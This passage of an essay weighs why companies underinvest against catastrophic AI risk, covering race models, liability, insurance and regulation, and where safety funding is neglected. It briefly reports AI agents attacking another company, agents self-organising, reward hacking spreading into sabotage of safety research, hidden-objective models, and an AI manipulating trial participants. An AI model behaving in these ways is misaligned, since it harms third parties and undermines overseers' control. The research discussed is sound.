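r is the reduction in the probability of the disaster, H is the harm and W is what the firm is worth. If the harm is below $1 trillion and the firm has to pay for all of it, the two rules give the same result. Above $1 trillion, they differ. For the $10 trillion disaster, society should buy the safeguard if it lowers the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, but the firm will buy it only if it lowers the risk by more than 2 points.

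Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for the harm it might do. A safeguard that saves such a firm $5 billion would save it the same amount whether the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, do $10 trillion or kill everyone. This is the best reason to expect companies to neglect the gravest dangers in particular, not just safety in general.

Developers have become less judgment-proof as they have grown. Trout (2025) wrote in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a sudden $20 billion liability might well bankrupt Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had seven times that liability in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The safeguard in the example would save $10 billion for a firm worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic briefly was on the day it listed, and a firm worth more than $4 trillion would buy it.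 Growth therefore gives developers more reason to prevent disasters that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but no company will ever be worth as much as everything human extinction would destroy.

The example also overstates the firm's incentive to prevent harm, because it assumes that the firm would have to pay. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few American precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents, and that the developer and the user both shape what a model does. If a firm expects to escape liability half the time, it will give correspondingly less weight to the damages it might owe.

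Companies can have motives besides profit, because most of the people in them don't want to cause deaths. Askell and colleagues assume a purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and don't think real companies are like that. A chief executive who believes that AI could cause extinction also has a personal stake in preventing it. But that executive may expect a less careful rival to build the same system a few months later, so waiting would seem to protect nobody.

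### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

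A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When enmity is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both start with complete safety, either can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by lowering its safety by one point. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, so the team gains one point of expected value. It also loses half a point, because the risk of disaster rises by one point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore cut their safety. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's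 AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from another cut has fallen to half a point and equals the loss, so they stop. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

With n teams, the safety level in this version is µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. When µ equals e, five teams would each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. Each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the extra risk from cutting its own safety.

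The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When skill matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher µ), teams gain less by cutting safety. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

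Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that assumes it is average. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by trying to overtake it. In all three versions, the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety.

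Today's developers resemble those in the full-information version of the model, since they sell their AI systems and anyone can compare them. They are also only months apart, which in the model leads to low safety. But the model exaggerates the danger in some ways. It has a single finish line, and each increase in safety slows development by the same amount, whereas some real safety work makes AI systems more useful.

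The results also depend heavily on enmity. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. This is a natural view for a company that would go bankrupt either way, though it would be strange for a person. A team that considers a disaster far worse than losing has an enmity close to 0. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk for two fully informed teams with a µ of 1 from 67% to about 10%. The race is therefore most dangerous when developers' losses are limited or when they don't believe the disaster could happen. The model doesn't cover disbelief, because all its teams know the true risk.

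### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each has a reason to rush. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful one earns nothing. Rushing pays better whatever the other company does, so both rush and earn 4 instead of 10.

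Now suppose fines or lost customers reduce the payoff for rushing by 3 points. A company that rushes alone earns 9, and if both rush, each earns 1. A company now does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too, so trust can help in a way it couldn't in the first case.

According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when all are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and suffer badly when everyone rushes. Cooperation is harder in a close race, because a company that rushes alone can take the lead.

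Repeated competition helps discourage rushing, since a company that rushes this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year. This works as long as companies expect to keep competing. A developer that could use AI to speed up its own research and leave the others far behind would have little reason to fear retaliation.

Askell and colleagues think openness builds trust. This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers discuss different kinds of information. A company can build trust by letting outsiders check how carefully it tests its models, without disclosing how capable its next model is, which may tempt rivals to gamble.

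Other industries have cooperated on safety, with mixed results. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and shares good practice, and chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties. If that is the reason, voluntary cooperation between AI developers will probably work best if a regulator oversees it.

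### The case that the market rewards safety

Companies have commercial reasons to make safe products. A bank will not pay for an AI agent that sometimes deletes its records, and a developer known for such accidents will lose customers to its rivals. Competition therefore makes products safer if customers can judge safety and care about it. Safe products also attract fewer lawsuits and less regulation.

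Amodei calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people accept jobs there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei does not use the term to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

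Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also concedes that Anthropic has more influence over rivals when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his experience of hiring thousands of people. He is well placed to see the effect, but he has an interest in believing his company makes the industry safer.

These forces work well against frequent failures. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of a customer's tasks and the customer runs 10,000 tasks a day, about 100 go wrong daily. The customer can measure the problem and switch to another developer.

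When disasters are rare, customers have much less evidence of how safe a company is. Suppose one developer's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1% chance. The first has a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without one, and the second has a 95% chance. The second developer is ten times as dangerous, but most likely neither will have a catastrophe in that time, so customers and journalists won't be able to tell from their records which is safer.

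Even visible accidents may not cost a developer much if the victims are not its customers. Trout surveyed economic research and found that markets punish companies more reliably for harming customers than for harming third parties, and that reputation becomes less effective as competition increases. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, yet OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% that quarter. New models and lower prices helped, and revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

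Recruits can judge a developer's safety work better than customers can. A researcher choosing between two developers may know which one tests its models seriously, and can ask awkward questions at the interview. This makes hiring the most promising way for the market to reward work against rare disasters. But even a well-informed recruit can't see how much a practice lowers the risk. Rivals will also more readily copy practices that demand little of them. Publishing a safety report takes little effort, whereas delaying a model by six months could lose a developer its lead. Amodei now wants legislation, which suggests he doesn't expect setting an example to be enough.

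The market can also reduce catastrophic risk indirectly if small failures and disasters have the same cause. Customers dislike agents that cheat on their tasks, and an agent that never cheated would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. But a developer might only teach its agents to cheat less visibly, which would satisfy customers and make the danger harder to detect.

### Liability and punitive damages

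The obvious remedy for an externality is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains why American law does this badly for AI. Victims usually have to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. If a developer runs all the standard tests and a criminal bypasses the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. Courts also rarely ask whether it was reasonable to release the model at all, just as they ask after a car accident whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was necessary.

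Weil proposes strict liability, which already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. They must pay for the harm that results from the danger, however careful they were. A developer could not avoid liability by following industry practice, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. But strict liability alone doesn't remove the limit on what a company can lose.

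Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation that victims receive, to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, since nobody could collect the money afterwards. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people, and a more capable system of that kind might have done far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk too.

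Suppose that 500 such near misses happen for every $10 trillion disaster, and that courts charge $20 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. If the $20 billion safeguard in the example reduces the risk of both in proportion, lowering the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point would also prevent an average of 2.5 near misses. The firm would save an average of $50 billion, the same amount society gains, so it would buy the safeguard.

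Punitive damages can account for a catastrophe only if there are enough near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Trout estimates that loss at about $20 billion for one company, so with ten near misses per catastrophe, damages would cover only about $200 billion, or 2% of the $10 trillion disaster in the example. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it might produce no near misses.

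A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, and would base damages on how closely the harm in the case is related to the larger risk. That is sensible but very hard to do. A court applying his rule to the Hugging Face attack would have to estimate how likely similar agents are to cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of many thousands.

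Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely way to change this. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also argues against three scholars who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

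American politicians disagree about how much liability developers should face. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making developers easier to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would need a public safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would remove liability for disasters that companies already have too little reason to prevent. OpenAI backed it,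 saying its approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and experts thought it unlikely to pass.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it, since much of the payout would go to victims it would never have compensated. If the law required insurance, the company would pay a yearly premium that reflected its risk, instead of paying nothing until a disaster bankrupted it. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved companies' behaviour. Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, so that a developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it.

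For the largest disasters, lower premiums alone would achieve little. If the firm in the example had $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout by half a percent of $20 billion, or $100 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the firm would not spend $20 billion on the safeguard to save $100 million. The insurance industry could not offer much more cover, because American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion, which must also cover fires, storms and car crashes.

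Insurers would therefore have to influence developers mainly by inspecting them, setting conditions and refusing to cover careless ones. Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers), that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. It could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone because rivals would benefit from the results. American car insurers already fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the developer would still bear the risk.

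Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him a financial interest in the idea, but his argument doesn't depend on insurers being public-spirited, because they would lose money if the developers they covered had accidents. His argument is weaker on whether insurers could judge the risk. They price car insurance using data from millions of past crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. If an insurer set its price too low, it would encourage the risky behaviour that insurance was supposed to prevent.

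Private insurers seem reluctant to take on even ordinary AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes growing interest in excluding AI from policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a market for AI insurance. If no insurer would sell catastrophe cover, requiring companies to buy it would amount to a ban.

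### Safety rules

Regulation can require a safeguard before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on what a company could pay afterwards. It also addresses the race more directly than liability or insurance, because it can impose the same delay on every competitor. In the two-company example, any penalty above 4 points makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies no longer need to trust each other. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market pressure together explain why drug companies, which also profit from being first, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

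A regulator has to know which safeguards work. If the $20 billion safeguard lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save society $10 billion, so requiring it would waste $10 billion. Nobody can currently measure such small changes in risk. Weil thinks no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Rules can also become outdated, and developers can move to countries with weaker ones.

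One compromise is to require developers to justify their own precautions. In September 2026, US senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would use developers' knowledge of their models. But if "reasonable" just means what other developers do, a careless industry could set itself a low standard.

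Anthropic has proposed letting the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, October 2026). This threshold would exempt most products and focus the government's power on the dangers that markets handle worst, but proving the threat in advance would be difficult.

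Governments can have the same motives as companies. Mills quotes a post in which President Trump repeated that he would not slow AI down and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will hesitate to impose a costly rule on its own developers if foreign developers don't have to follow it.

### Why extinction and war need other remedies

After human extinction, nobody could sue and no insurer could pay. Weil's punitive damages could still work beforehand, but only if smaller accidents gave warning. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for the disasters that no private insurer can cover. For extinction, this premium would be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. In the earlier example, a tax equal to the expected harm would fall by $50 billion if the firm bought the safeguard, and no one would have to collect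 anything after the disaster. But the government would have to estimate the risk, and every developer would have a large financial interest in disputing the estimate.

Safety rules are the best of these remedies for preventing extinction, because they can stop a dangerous model before anyone trains or releases it. But they have to cover every developer that could build one. A rule that prevents most car crashes is useful even if a few drivers ignore it, whereas a national AI rule might make most companies in one country safe and still leave everyone exposed to a developer elsewhere.

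War is even harder to address with these remedies. Governments can generally block lawsuits against themselves, and Weil points out that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. A victim could hardly prove that a particular model caused a war if it only helped convince one government that its rival was about to become unbeatable. Trout notes that existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and nuclear harm. A domestic regulator could forbid a company from selling certain military systems, but the government could build them itself, and the ban would not apply to a rival government.

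## Finding the safety work that companies leave undone

Companies have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, but they still do a lot of safety work because much of it also improves their products. A foundation that funds more of the same work changes very little. To find better uses for its money, it has to compare what one more dollar or researcher would achieve on different problems.

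### What an extra dollar achieves

The usual method multiplies three factors. According to *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it in about 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which is now the funder Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a version with exact units in late 2014. That version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice:

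- Importance is the good done by solving each percentage point of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

When you multiply them, the percentages cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

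The formula also works for people if you replace dollars with researchers.

Suppose solving problem A would be worth $10 trillion, and A already receives $1 billion a year in funding. Solving problem B would be worth a tenth as much, but B receives a hundredth of the funding. Increasing either problem's funding by 1% would solve 0.01% of that problem.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: good done per 1% solved | $100 billion | $10 billion |
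| Tractability: % solved per 1% more funding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neglectedness: % more funding per extra $1 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| Good done per extra $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

An extra dollar does ten times as much good on problem B, although B is much smaller, because $1 million barely changes a $1 billion budget but increases a $10 million budget by a tenth.

In the example, returns diminish as funding grows. Solving another 0.01% of a problem costs $100,000 when the budget is $10 million, but $10 million when the budget is $1 billion. 80,000 Hours thinks most problems roughly follow this pattern, since people take the best opportunities first. B's advantage therefore shrinks as its funding grows, and disappears once B receives $100 million a year.

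### Subtracting what companies will do anyway

The calculation goes wrong if it counts only charities and governments, because companies also have commercial reasons to fund safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three such incentives. The research can make products more useful, satisfy regulators, or improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits. For example, researchers first developed training on human ratings as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, so companies would have paid for it even if they had not cared about safety.

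A corrected formula adds the companies' work to the existing effort:

good done per extra dollar = V × t / (F + C)

V is the value of solving the whole problem and t is its tractability. F is what people spend to solve the problem, and C is what companies spend on the same work for commercial reasons. If companies spend nothing, an extra dollar on problem B does $1,000 of good. If they spend $490 million, it does only $20 of good, a fifth of what it would do on problem A.

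If a company would solve a safety problem in two years anyway, a foundation that solves it now gains two years of protection, which is valuable mainly if dangerous models arrive in that time. Companies may also respond to a donation by cutting their own spending on the same work. If they cut 60 cents for each dollar donated, total spending rises by only 40 cents.

80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and instead gives the problem a lower tractability score, because other people have already tried many of the promising approaches. Adjusting either score works, but adjusting both would count the same work twice.

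### What companies published

To find evidence of what companies already do, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one area and considered what a company would gain from working in that area.

| Research area | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
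| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) | 19 | Moderate: attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations) | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: limits could make agents less useful |
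| Honest AI | 3 | Strong if the methods work: fewer false answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Negative: bad publicity and legal risk |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | Weak: few customers would notice |

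The first four areas account for 86% of the papers. Interpretability is the least obvious of the four, since customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect that company's history and values more than commercial incentives in general.

Even the most crowded area contains neglected work, such as research on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. But it still needs years of research, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer techniques that bring benefits sooner.

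The number of papers is only a rough guide to effort. Companies may keep robustness research secret so that attackers cannot study it. The search also missed some of Google DeepMind's work on groups of agents, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a later count of companies' publications, similarly warns that its number may have little to do with what readers want to know.

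Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected. Model organisms are AI models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can test remedies. Publishing such work might alarm customers, encourage regulation and give a court evidence that the company knew about a danger. Multi-agent safety concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact, and it is often unclear who is responsible. In safety by design, researchers look for alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, that would be easier to prove safe, but companies may not be willing to wait for them.

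### How the forecast turned out

The forecast failed most clearly for model organisms. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim, then challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. Later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that became broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a single field.

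Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue this research against its commercial interest, but they did not expect the incentives to change much. The incentives probably did change once companies were selling agents that write software. Cheating on programming tasks was then a fault that customers could see, so research into its causes became commercially useful.

The forecast for multi-agent safety was partly right. Google DeepMind researchers discussed the dangers of large networks of agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), and OpenAI had to study the subject after about 1,200 of its agents organised themselves in July 2026. But those agents all belonged to OpenAI, so nobody doubted which company was responsible. If agents from three developers had caused the damage together, each developer could have blamed the others. Research on interactions between different companies'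 agents therefore still looks like a good use of outside money.

The forecast has held up best for safety by design. The leading companies still rely on deep learning, and much of the work on alternatives takes place elsewhere. For example, Delaney and colleagues mention a £59 million British government programme that aims to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

They also predicted that companies would take up control, which means using a possibly misaligned model in ways that prevent it from doing harm. The non-profit Redwood Research developed this approach with philanthropic money, and Google DeepMind had endorsed it by 2025, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues note in *Expert Survey* (2025). Companies stopped neglecting control because the outside funding had worked. An area that companies later enter can therefore be an excellent choice for a funder, if the funder gets there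 first and the companies would not have entered without that funding.

### Neglected harms from ordinary products

If neglect by companies is a reason to work on a risk, some non-catastrophic risks may qualify too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. It also searched all the papers for words connected with eight kinds of risk from products in use, such as bad medical advice and misinformation, and found matches in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers.

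The counts below give each institution credit according to its share of a paper's authors.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Universities published about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as companies overall. The two published nearly the same number on accuracy, but universities published more than six times as many on misinformation. This fits the theory of externalities well, since invented facts drive customers away, while misinformation often harms people who are not customers. Companies seem to neglect harm to outsiders whether it is small or enormous.

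Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies also avoid research that could produce evidence against them in court. They think concern about existential risk has drawn company researchers towards dangers within the model and away from what happens to its users. If so, companies neglect some ordinary harms partly because they pay attention to extreme ones, which counts against the claim that they neglect the gravest risks.

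The word search is crude. It counts papers on reward hacking, meaning cheating to get a better score, as research on behavioural effects. It also misses unpublished work, such as a product team making a chatbot more accurate. In the same data, safety and reliability research makes up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities', so companies do not neglect safety as a whole compared with academics.

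Some of these harms will be hard for outsiders to study. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, a researcher needs records of conversations over many months, and only the company has them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to such records, with legal protection for companies that share them. Until that happens, a funder may achieve more by campaigning for access than by paying for studies that outside researchers cannot carry out.

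### What experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts which technical research deserves more money. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of research areas they knew about, from a list of 105, on a scale from 1 to 5. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's average ratings for the two to get a "promise" score out of 25.

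| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
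| 5 | Tests for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 7 | Tests for groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Outside the top 15 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The survey has no separate score for neglectedness, but the tractability score partly covers it, because an expert who thought an area already had plenty of money should have doubted that another $10 million would help. The five-point scale is a larger problem, because an area that deserves 100 times as much money as another cannot score 100 times as high.

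The exact order means little, because very few people rated each area. Only three experts rated tests for weapons of mass destruction, and if one of them had scored tractability one point lower, the area would have dropped from second place to fifth. Experts may also have favoured their own fields, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. The threshold for severe harm was 100 deaths, so the results are of little use for judging extinction risk.

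The broad pattern is more reliable. Tests and monitoring did well, and general theory of machine learning did badly. Companies already publish many safety evaluations, but a company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass, and so does a contractor that wants the company's business again. Because a company cannot evaluate itself independently, Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluations however much companies spend on them.

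Multi-agent research looks like an even better candidate. Every area in that category ranked in the top 30, and Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on it.

Several areas of computer security scored high on importance but low on tractability, including access control and the protection of a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million over several years. The low tractability scores may therefore mean only that the question specified too little money.

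### Benchmarks that improve anyway

A company can appear to make progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They gave dozens of language models a capability score each, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks followed these scores.

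Scores on many safety tests were closely correlated with models' general capability. More capable models generally did better on TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They were also more dangerous, as measured by tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Scores for some other properties, including certain kinds of bias, did not rise with capability.

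Small differences in how a property is measured can change whether it appears to improve with capability. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, improved strongly with capability because it also rewards correct answers, but a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy did not.

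Funders can use these correlations as a cheap test of whether companies will do the work anyway. If a benchmark improves whenever models become more capable, companies will raise the score through their normal business, and outside money adds little. The property it measures can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in some ways. Ordinary progress worsens dangers that grow with capability, such as knowledge of weapons, so somebody has to work on those deliberately. However, the correlations come from old models, so a funder would need to repeat the test on current ones.

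### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents can now do some safety research, which changes how tractable different problems are. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

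Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety projects. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little real judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

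The difference makes sense because an agent that wants to reduce sycophancy can try many methods and keep whichever scores best, whereas a research proposal can't be scored until somebody has done the research. Automation therefore helps most with failures that people already know how to measure. It also makes bad benchmarks more harmful, because agents can put enormous effort into improving a number that has little to do with safety.

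AI agents make measurable problems easier to solve, which helps the researchers that outside funders support. But companies have the best models and the most computing power, so they can do more of this work too. A researcher who spends a year reducing a well-known failure may find that a company's agents did the same in a week. The researcher would probably do better to spend that year deciding what to measure and looking for failures that no test covers yet.

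### Money and staff

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. With the other large funders, the total for 2026 may be between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, though some grants count towards more than one funder's figure. Anthropic spent $1 billion on its operations about every five days in the third quarter.

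Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The survey's question about $10 million looks dated next to grants of this size, and philanthropists can now fund large security programmes.

If returns diminish as they do in the example of problems A and B, tripling the budget cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third. Coefficient Giving says it is still finding many good projects and is limited mainly by its own staff time. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. An additional skilled researcher or grant-maker may therefore be worth more at present than a donation equal to their salary.

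Few people work on AI safety. About 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety and its governance in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, although such counts miss many academics. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that about 373 people worked on safety at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their staff.

How companies divide their computing power is another measure of what they do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report this division. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power at the time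 to alignment. But the 6% figure covers a single week, and some valuable safety research needs very little computing power.

The stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, according to an estimate that Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A tenth of that, spent each year, would be roughly $40 billion. Most of it would probably go to other causes, but even a twentieth of the $40 billion would double the present total for AI safety. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) models how much would reach AI safety and how much the field could use well.

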